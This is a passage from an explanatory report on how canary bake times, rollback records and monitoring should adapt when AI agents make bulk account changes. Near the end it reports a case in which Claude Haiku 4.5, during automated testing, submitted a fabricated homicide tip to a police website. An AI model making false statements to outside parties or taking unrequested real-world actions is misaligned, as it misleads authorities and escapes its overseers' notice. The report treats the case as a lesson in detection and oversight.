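Agents that can't bypass a company's stages and health checks have to wait at each one. Companies use agents largely to finish work sooner, so a long wait can seem to defeat the purpose. How much the wait delays the work depends on whether the company has one change to make or hundreds.

### One job with and without a bake

Suppose that staff would take two weeks to edit the 10,000 accounts and an agent takes one hour.

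| Bake time | Total with staff | Total with an agent | Bake's share of the agent's total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 1 hour | 0% | 336 times |
| 24 hours | 15 days | 25 hours | 96% | 14 times |
| 7 days | 21 days | 7 days 1 hour | 99.4% | 3 times |
| 30 days | 44 days | 30 days 1 hour | 99.9% | 1.5 times |

With a 24-hour bake, using an agent instead of staff cuts the job from 15 days to 25 hours, even though the bake's share of the total rises from about 7% to 96%. With a 30-day bake, the agent cuts the job only from 44 days to 30, and a faster agent could save at most about another hour.

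The agent saves the same amount of time in every row, almost 14 days. The cost formula for choosing a bake time does not include working time, so if 30 days was the right wait when staff made the edits, it is still right for the agent, unless the agent changes how likely or how costly a fault is.

The wait is a bigger drawback when the agent could do something staff could never have done in time. If a rival cuts its prices for a weekend, an agent could match them within an hour, but a 24-hour wait before widening the change would use up half the weekend.

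The staff's slow pace also gave the company some protection. Staff working steadily would have changed about 5,000 accounts by the time the first seven-day tokens expired, and could have stopped there. An agent with a 24-hour bake would have changed all 10,000 by then. A company that hands the work to an agent and keeps its old one-day bake is therefore less safe than before.

### One change a day, or 1,400 at once

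Google advises running only one canary at a time. If each canary bakes for 24 hours, only one change can go through per day. An agent that prepares a change every hour would then add 23 changes a day to the queue. After 30 days, 690 changes would be waiting, and the newest would not reach its canary for nearly two years.

Many teams would exceed one change a day even without such an agent. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit is a newsletter from CircleCI, which sells a service for such runs. On the main branch, the shared copy of the code that finished work goes into, the median workflow ran about 1.7 times a day. The top 5% ran about 18 times a day, 10.4 times the median. Not every run leads to a release, but 20 changes a day is realistic for a busy team.

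The alternative is to run canaries at the same time. Confident Commit explains Little's Law, a result from 1961 about any stable system that work passes through. The average time each item spends in the system equals the number of items in progress divided by the number finished per day. For canaries, this gives

**changes baking at once = changes started per day × bake time in days**

At 20 changes a day with a one-day bake, 20 are baking at any time. At 200 a day with a one-week bake, there are 1,400. Suppose each canary consists of 100 accounts, picked at random from the 10,000:

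| | 20 changes baking | 1,400 changes baking |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries that an average account belongs to | 0.2 | 14 |
| Accounts in no canary | About 8,200 | Almost certainly none |
| Pairs of changes that could interfere with each other | 190 | About 979,000 |

With 1,400 changes baking, the operators have no untouched accounts to use as a control group. They can still compare the 100 accounts that have a particular change with the 9,900 that don't, because random selection spreads the other changes evenly over both groups. If one change breaks every account it reaches, all 100 accounts in its canary fail, compared with about 1% of the accounts in any other canary.

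This comparison stops working once the operators promote the change, because every account then has it. Suppose agents promote 20 changes a day and the invoices on the 1st are wrong. Any of the 600 or so changes since the last invoice run could be the cause. With a test copy of the billing system, staff could undo half of those changes, draft an invoice, check whether the error is gone, and keep halving. They would find the cause in about ten runs, which would take about ten months if they had to wait for the real monthly run each time.

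Halving the list works only if staff can undo one half without breaking the other, and this becomes harder as agents build on each other's work. For example, suppose one agent mistakenly moves accounts from a flat fee to a per-user plan on the 3rd. On the 10th, another agent sets discounts as a percentage of the per-user price, and on the 17th a third sends customers a forecast of their bills. When the first invoices expose the error, restoring the flat fee leaves the discounts with no price to apply to and makes the forecasts wrong.

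Risk also accumulates when a change depends on others that are still unproven. If each change has a 5% chance of a fault, one that depends on four others has a 23% chance of containing or inheriting a fault. Its canary may not reveal a fault that occurs only in combination with another new change, because two random canaries of 100 accounts share only one account on average.

The operators could instead test each day's 20 changes together in one canary. But if each change has a 5% chance of being faulty, 64% of these bundles would contain at least one faulty change, and stopping a bundle also delays the sound changes in it.

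### Whether faster changes cause more incidents

These costs would matter less if agents made fewer mistakes than people, but the evidence on AI tools, most of it from software development, is not encouraging.

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, surveys people who develop and run software. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) finds that heavier AI use is now associated with higher throughput, unlike the year before, and still with less stable delivery, meaning that more changes fail or need rework. According to DORA's description, quoted by the analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the comparison estimates what two people with the same traits, environment and processes would report if one used more AI than the other. Because the data are survey answers, they show an association but can't prove that AI caused the instability.

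DORA's *ROI of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) treats instability as a business cost. According to InfoQ (2026), its sample calculator assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, at a cost of $344,000 in downtime. The number of changes can also rise. At the streaming company Spotify, monthly code changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). If a company goes from 100 changes a month to 200 and its failure rate rises as the calculator assumes, it goes from five failures a month to 12, mostly because it makes more changes.

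Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses records from companies' own systems on 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Faros sells tools for measuring and managing this kind of work, so it benefits if the problem looks serious.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
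|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | +34% |
| Code changes merged per developer | +16% |
| Code changes merged without any review | +31% |
| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per code change | +243% |
| Deployments per week (about a tenth of the data) | −11% |

AI use mostly rose over those two years, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changed during that time. The two incident figures are also hard to reconcile. A single team with 58% more incidents a month and 243% more per code change would be making less than half as many changes as before, yet Faros finds that developers merged more. The averages may come from different sets of teams. The monthly figure seems safer to use, and it still rose faster than the number of completed tasks.

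DORA concludes that AI amplifies a company's existing strengths and weaknesses, so strong engineering practices offer some protection, but Faros finds the same decline at companies with strong practices. If Faros is right, a company with good tests and few past failures can't assume that its old bake times are still long enough.

More recent CircleCI data, reported in Confident Commit, shows that the share of main-branch runs that succeed has recovered from a five-year low and that developers now repair failures sooner. But since the first quarter of 2026, daily activity has grown by 40% on unfinished work and 17% on the main branch, so teams seem to be starting more work than they can finish.

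Spotify offers the closest example of bulk changes by agents. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, its head of technology, Tyson Singer, says the company's system for automated changes now handles complex edits by agents, including a three-day Java migration across its backend services. This year an automated upgrade passed all the checks and then failed in production, affecting users. Singer does not think AI-assisted code is inherently worse. Each release of the mobile app can look healthy while small regressions build up, and a faster pace exposes the gaps in Spotify's measurements sooner.

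Spotify now schedules automated changes for the working hours of the team that owns the software, so that somebody is there to respond. If the team works eight hours a day from Monday to Friday, this adds an average wait of about 15 hours for a change that is ready at a random time.

None of these sources measures how long problems take to appear after an agent makes a change. Faros counts incidents per month but does not report the time between each faulty change and the incident it caused. Agents acting on their own opened fewer than 1% of the proposed code changes in its data, so the results are mostly about people using AI tools. The extra incidents could all have appeared within an hour of the change, in which case short waits would be enough, or many of them could have taken weeks.

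### Adding friction

Amazon slowed down changes to its retail systems in response to several serious website outages in one week of March 2026. During one, customers could not check out, reach their accounts or see prices for six hours, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 of its most critical retail systems, which The Safety Mag says was meant to add "controlled friction" to changes. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before deploying it, according to NDTV.

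Accounts differ on how far AI was to blame. Amazon had warned internally about AI-assisted changes, but it said that only one incident directly involved AI tools, and that the cause was an engineer acting on inaccurate information, not faulty AI-written code. Both accounts could be true, since a tool can contribute to an outage by giving bad advice without writing any of the code. Olejnik, an outside expert quoted by Fortune, called the outages an argument against "speed for its own sake" and said companies would deploy AI regardless.

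There is a good case for making changes wait, because a wait slows work by a small, predictable amount, while one bad change can stop a whole business for hours. Waiting also gives people time to notice faults that nobody thought to test for, and a company can introduce a wait in a day without building anything. Amazon limited the slowdown by applying the reset only to its most critical systems.

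But two reviews can't replace a bake, and reviewers are short of time. In the Faros AI data, the median wait for a first review rose by 157% as teams used more AI, and Osmani argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review is now the main constraint. Requiring two people to review every agent's change would lengthen that wait, and tired reviewers may approve changes without reading them properly.

### Replacing the wait with faster tests

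Joe Magerramov, a distinguished engineer at Amazon Web Services, argued for faster testing in his October 2025 blog post *The new calculus of AI-based coding*. One reason to agree is that a team making ten times as many changes, each as risky as before, will have ten times as many incidents. To keep the number of incidents the same, the team has to make each change ten times safer, and a longer bake doesn't reduce the number of faulty changes that reach the canary.

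AI can make thorough testing less work. AWS Podcast's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle and Developing at the Speed of AI* (2026), an episode with Magerramov, gives the example of testing a system end to end with fake dependencies, which stand in for the other systems it connects to. Teams used to find this impractical because the stand-ins took so much work to build. Magerramov also wants fast feedback, so that one faulty change does not halt the whole pipeline.

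On Magerramov's team, every code change carries the name of an engineer who has to review it and answer for it. In an online discussion of *The new calculus of AI-based coding*, one commenter compared this to a self-driving car whose driver gets the blame when it crashes. Another replied that the engineer knows about the responsibility from the start and can modify the code. That reply is fair as long as the engineer has time to read the code. An engineer with 200 changes to review in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each.

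Fast tests can replace a wait only for effects that a test can trigger early, such as a wrong amount on an invoice. A fake dependency does only what its developer expects the real one to do, so it leaves out any job the developer doesn't know about. Magerramov also writes mainly about program code, which is usually easier to undo than edits to accounts.

### Different waits for different changes

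A company can also set each wait according to how late the harm would appear and whether anyone could undo it. A wording mistake on a help page shows at once and takes a minute to correct, so an hour's bake is enough. A wrong token lifetime appears late, but the agent can reissue 10,000 tokens in minutes, so a short bake may be enough if somebody keeps watching the canary accounts. A wrong retention period also appears late, and the company may never recover the deleted records, so the bake should last until somebody has checked the first deletion run.

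Suppose that an agent makes 20 changes a day:

| Changes per day | When harm would appear | Bake time | Number baking at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | At once, and easy to undo | 1 hour | 0.7 |
| 3 | After a nightly job | 1 day | 3 |
| 1 | After a monthly billing run | 30 days | 30 |
| **20** | | **1.7 days on average** | **About 34** |

If every change had to wait 30 days before being widened, 600 would be waiting at once. Sorting the changes cuts this to 34 without shortening the wait for the billing change.

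The weak point is sorting changes into the right groups. EE's 2008 change to its call records would have looked harmless and easy to undo, yet it led to overcharging six years later. If one in 100 of the quick changes belongs in a slower group, a misplaced change gets through about every six days. An agent should not choose the group for its own changes. A simple rule would assign each change by the setting it touches, with a long wait for any setting nobody has classified yet.

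For account settings, this seems better than one long wait for every change or no wait. Once a company has a reliable early test for one kind of change, it can shorten the wait for that kind and leave the other waits unchanged.

### When the delayed change is a security fix

Delaying a new price plan costs a company some revenue, while delaying a security fix leaves it open to attack. The number of security fixes is growing quickly because AI tools are finding so many flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Giving each of that month's fixes its own one-day canary, one after another, would take more than three years. Software makers normally bundle their fixes, so a customer who holds back an update because of one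 bad fix may go without the others too.

Hurrying also has risks. A security executive told The Straits Times that emergency fixes reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) covers a series of outages that November, one of which took down an internal network at the US National Security Agency. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said some systems did "not come back up" after urgent fixes to PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance, and the government found no sign that the outages were connected.

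A longer wait would not have prevented all of them. Microsoft traced its outage of 11 November partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer. The defect surfaced during a server upgrade, at least seven weeks after installation began. Microsoft said AI agents were not the cause, and has not said whether the fix was for security.

Most security flaws do not justify an emergency. Of about 100,000 that became public in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, since some attacks go undetected. But the risk can rise during the wait. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report on criminals who use language models to identify a flaw from its published fix. A company that hasn't yet installed the fix then has a flaw that attackers know how to use.

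The invented cost example gives an idea of how far the right wait can vary. There, a faulty change costs $500,000 and one change in 20 is faulty. Suppose that an attack through the unfixed flaw would cost $2 million:

| Chance of an attack per day | Cost of waiting one day | Best of the waits compared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | $40 | 30 days |
| 0.02% | $400 | 7 days |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | 1 day |
| 1% | $20,000 | None |

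Even in the last row, the company should try the fix on a few machines first, because 40% of the faults in that example cause harm immediately.

A company can sometimes reduce the daily risk while a fix bakes, for instance with a firewall rule that blocks the known attack. If the rule stops nine attacks out of ten, the daily risk falls from 1% to 0.1%, which is low enough to let the fix bake for a day. The rule is also a hurried bulk change and could block legitimate customers, so it needs a short canary of its own.

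## Watching and undoing after the bake has ended

Even a well-chosen bake misses some faults. In the invented mix of faults used for the cost calculation, 16% appear after a seven-day bake has ended, and a fault like UniSuper's takes a year to appear. No company can hold back every change for a year, so somebody has to keep watching after promotion and be able to undo the change.

Staff who edited accounts last month can usually remember what they did and why, but if an AI agent made the changes, there may be nobody to ask. Agents are usually designed to complete a task, reset and discard what they learned, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works. By the time a late fault appears, the session that caused it has usually ended.

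### The record an agent should leave

The company therefore needs a record that somebody who never saw the session can use. For each edit, it should contain:

- the account and the setting
- the old value and the new one
- the time of the edit
- a label shared by all the edits in the same bulk change

The record also needs the agent's instructions, the version of the contract it worked from, and a dated list of events that could still reveal an error. In the 10,000-account example, the agent made 30,000 edits. At 200 bytes per edit, the entries would take up about 6 MB, so there is no need to save space by keeping only a summary.

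The old values matter because they differ between accounts. If 300 customers had negotiated a special plan before the change, moving everyone back to the standard plan would fix most accounts but leave those 300 on the wrong plan.

The editing tool should log each edit just before making it, instead of relying on the agent to report at the end. If the agent stops after 6,200 accounts, staff can then see where it stopped. Ding and colleagues also warn that when agents condense their memories, they can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs.

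Access tokens are an exception. The record shouldn't contain the old tokens, because anyone who read them could connect as the customer. To undo that edit, staff would issue new tokens with the right lifetime.

The record also has to outlast the change it describes. If the company stored it with the customer data, the agent's mistaken 30-day limit would apply to the record too, and the deletion job would remove it on Sunday the 6th of the next month, five days after the first wrong invoices.

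### A dated list for the 10,000 accounts

On the day of promotion, the list might look like this:

| Date | Event still to come | Owner | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday the 4th, overnight | First nightly count of users on all accounts | Harris, billing | Charges so far against the contract, for 20 accounts |
| Sunday the 8th | First deletion run | Novak, storage | Records deleted per account against the previous week |
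| Tuesday the 10th | First token renewals in the canary | Patel, customer access | All 100 accounts reconnect |
| Wednesday the 11th | First token renewals elsewhere | Patel, customer access | The other 9,900 accounts reconnect |
| Sunday the 15th | First purge of deleted records | Novak, storage | Deletions on the 8th were correct, confirmed before the purge |
| 1st of next month | First invoices | Harris, billing | Draft invoices against signed contracts, for 20 accounts |
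| Within a year | First annual renewal of each contract | Harris, billing | Renewal price against the contract |

Reading the list can itself expose an error. The agent would calculate the token dates from the seven-day lifetime it had entered, but the contract allows ninety days. On the 4th, Patel could see that the first renewals were due about three months too early and correct the tokens before any customer lost a connection.

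Each event needs one named owner to check it, because team members can each assume that somebody else is checking. The owner should report that they did the check, and a missing report should trigger an alert. Otherwise, a missed check can go unnoticed, like the daily job in Wu's study that nobody had added to the schedule. The annual renewal is the easiest event to miss because its owner may have changed jobs by then, so the company has to pass the task to whoever takes over the job.

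### How long undo must remain possible

Staff can repair a late error completely only if the means of undoing it still exist when they finish the work. Counting from the day of the change, this requires

**recovery window > onset delay + detection delay + repair time**

Suppose the storage service keeps deleted records for 14 days and nobody does the checks on the list. The agent cuts the retention period on Tuesday the 3rd, the deletion job runs on Sunday the 8th, and the service purges the records on Sunday the 22nd. The invoices go out on the 1st of the next month. Staff answering a complaint that day open the customer's history and find most of it missing. Restoring it would take two days.

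The onset delay is five days, the detection delay is 23 and the repair time is two, for a total of 30 days. The recovery window is only 19 days, five before the deletion and 14 after it, so the records had been unrecoverable for nine days by the time anybody looked.

A soft-delete period starts when the job deletes the data, so it only has to exceed the detection delay plus the repair time, which total 25 days here. But if the company keeps a saved copy of the old settings for 14 days from the edit, and the onset delay is longer than that, the copy will be gone before the problem begins.

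| How staff find the retention error | Days needed after the deletion | Is a 7-day soft delete enough? | 14-day? | 30-day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on the day after the deletion run | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Token failures on the 10th lead to a wider check | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Complaint on the day of the first invoice | 25 | No | No | Yes |
| Complaint 90 days after the first invoice | 115 | No | No | No |

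Checking sooner is usually cheaper than storing deleted data for months. Staff who find an error should suspend the purge before starting the repair, if the service allows it. The Home Office needed 15 weeks to restore its police records, which is longer than many recovery windows.

### A false tip that took 72 days to find

A detection delay of two months is realistic for an AI agent. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form on 18 July, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

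Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police on 7 October, after 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They found the tip in their records only after Anthropic contacted them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators.

An error alert would probably not have caught the false homicide tip, because the submission went through. According to ABC News, Anthropic's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, entering personal data and anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. A daily list of the forms the model had sent would have given someone a chance to spot the tip in July. Anthropic stopped the automated testing process after the discovery, according to KSL's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide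 tip to Philadelphia police website*.

This case involved a single form, so it provides no evidence about how bulk changes fail. The false tip also existed from the first minute, so a longer bake would have helped only if somebody had been reading the submissions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But if the agent had deleted records and gone unnoticed for as long, a 30-day recovery window would have closed six weeks before staff found out.

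### Why undo gets harder with time

A day after a bulk change, staff can undo most of it by restoring the old values. This gets harder as later edits replace the new values or depend on them. Suppose a bulk change moves 10,000 accounts to a new billing plan, and each day 1% of the accounts get an edit that replaces the new plan or relies on it. Restoring the old plan would then be wrong, or at least doubtful, for 100 accounts after one day, about 2,450 after 28 days and about 6,000 after 90.

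A careful undo tool therefore checks each account before restoring it. It should compare the time of the last edit with the time in the record and leave any account with a later edit for a person to decide. Comparing the current value with the one the agent wrote isn't enough, because a customer may have deliberately chosen the per-user plan on the 20th, and the account would look the same as one that only the agent had edited. The tool should also check for settings that depend on the plan, such as a discount calculated from the per-user price.

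The old value may also no longer work, for instance because the company has withdrawn the old plan. Or a newer backup may have replaced the good copy, as happened at Azure Front Door. After a few months, it may be safer to work out the right value from the contract than to restore the old one.

Undoing 10,000 edits is itself a bulk change, so staff should try it on a few accounts first. At NatWest, going back to the old software did more damage than the upgrade.

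### Research on undo for agents

Researchers have started to build undo into agents, mostly to let them recover from mistakes during a task. *AgentRewind* (2026) saves checkpoints of an agent's context (the information it is working from) and the state of its environment. The agent can return to a checkpoint and try again, with notes from the failed attempt.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) points out that AgentRewind relies mainly on the agent to start the recovery, which is little use for an invoice error that appears a month after the session ended. The paper also warns that information an agent keeps after a rollback can be out of date. An agent that remembers moving every customer to the per-user plan might set discounts for that plan after staff have restored the flat fee.

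Other work separates the agent from the outside world more clearly. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of an agent's long-term memory at every change and lets users ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier one, but it does not try to undo effects in outside services. *Revisable by Design* (2026) explains that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point because the context is data, while how far anyone can reverse a change to the outside world depends on the action. For example, staff can restore a billing plan but cannot recreate a purged record.

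The settings researchers have used are also simpler than a company's live accounts. GA-Rollback, an earlier system, steps back through environments it can replay, but a company cannot replay a month of customers' payments. Its developers tested GA-Rollback together with a method in which agents reflect on their mistakes. Another system, WebRollback, handles browser navigation.

In their survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability". They find that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from errors in it. They propose a test that scores recovery as well as answer quality, and in their pilot they find that current memory tools do not expose some of the information needed for oversight.

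Nobody appears to have published a test of undoing an agent's bulk edits weeks later, after people and other agents have changed the same accounts. Until somebody does, a company can run its own drill. A week after the change, staff could restore copies of 20 accounts in a test system and compare the results with the record.

### Keeping some accounts unchanged

The operators can keep a control group after promotion by leaving 100 accounts on the old settings until after the first invoice run. Suppose 5% of the invoices for changed accounts are wrong, and none of the invoices for the 100 unchanged accounts are. If the change had nothing to do with the errors, the chance of seeing none in the control group would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. With only 20 unchanged accounts, that chance would be 36%, which is too high to conclude that the change was responsible.

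Unchanged groups are most useful when agents make many changes, such as the 600 or so that could have caused a wrong monthly invoice. Suppose each change leaves out 100 accounts chosen at random, so that the average account misses six changes. If one change causes a wrong invoice for every account it affects, only the 100 accounts it left out will get correct ones. Any other change's unchanged group would include only about one of those 100, so staff could identify the cause the same day without undoing anything.

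To keep 100 customers on the old settings for comparison, the company has to keep those settings working, and it may not always have the right to withhold the change. A new contract may require the change for everyone, and the company should not leave customers without a security fix for the sake of a comparison.

The canary accounts also need their own chart after promotion. When all 100 lose their connections on Tuesday the 10th, they make up only 1% of the company's accounts, so operators could miss the failure on a company-wide chart and with it their one day's warning.

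The timing of the failures can also help identify the cause. If the other accounts fail exactly 24 hours after the canary, the change probably started a timer. If both groups fail on the same day, the cause could be a calendar fault or something unrelated, and staff can use the unchanged accounts to help tell which.

### Four to eight more weeks of watching

*AI Feature Soak Windows* (Tian Pan, 2026) proposes a formal observation period after full rollout. It covers features built on language models, such as chatbots, rather than edits made by agents. Pan argues that a two-week canary catches crashes but misses slow trends, such as rising costs that nobody notices until a bill arrives in week six. Pan therefore recommends that the team watch for another four to eight weeks at full traffic, with the previous version ready to restore, and finish only when it has completed a written checklist.

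Watching for longer can reveal trends that weekly comparisons miss. In one of Pan's examples, a chatbot's refusal rate rises by half a percentage point a week, too little to stand out. After eight weeks it has risen four points, which is obvious to anyone who compares it with the rate at launch.

Pan presents no measurements to support watching for four to eight weeks, and the period fits account edits only roughly, since four weeks is slightly shorter than a 30-day billing cycle. The checklist is a better guide because it requires the team to watch at least one full cycle of every relevant period, including quarterly ones. A quarter lasts 13 weeks, so the team could have to keep watching well beyond the eighth week.

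Because every account already has the change by this stage, watching helps only while staff can still undo or correct the damage.

Pan acknowledges that the proposal is hard to sustain. The team has to keep testing the old version against current data, and somebody has to refresh the test questions every week. Managers want to declare the launch finished, and colleagues are tempted to delete the old version as soon as the canary ends.

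The work also adds up quickly when agents make many changes. At 20 changes a day, an eight-week watch would cover 1,120 changes at once. Checking each one for five minutes a week would take 93 hours, the work of more than two full-time staff. With a dated list, staff only need to check a change when an event is due, and they can close many changes after the first nightly run.
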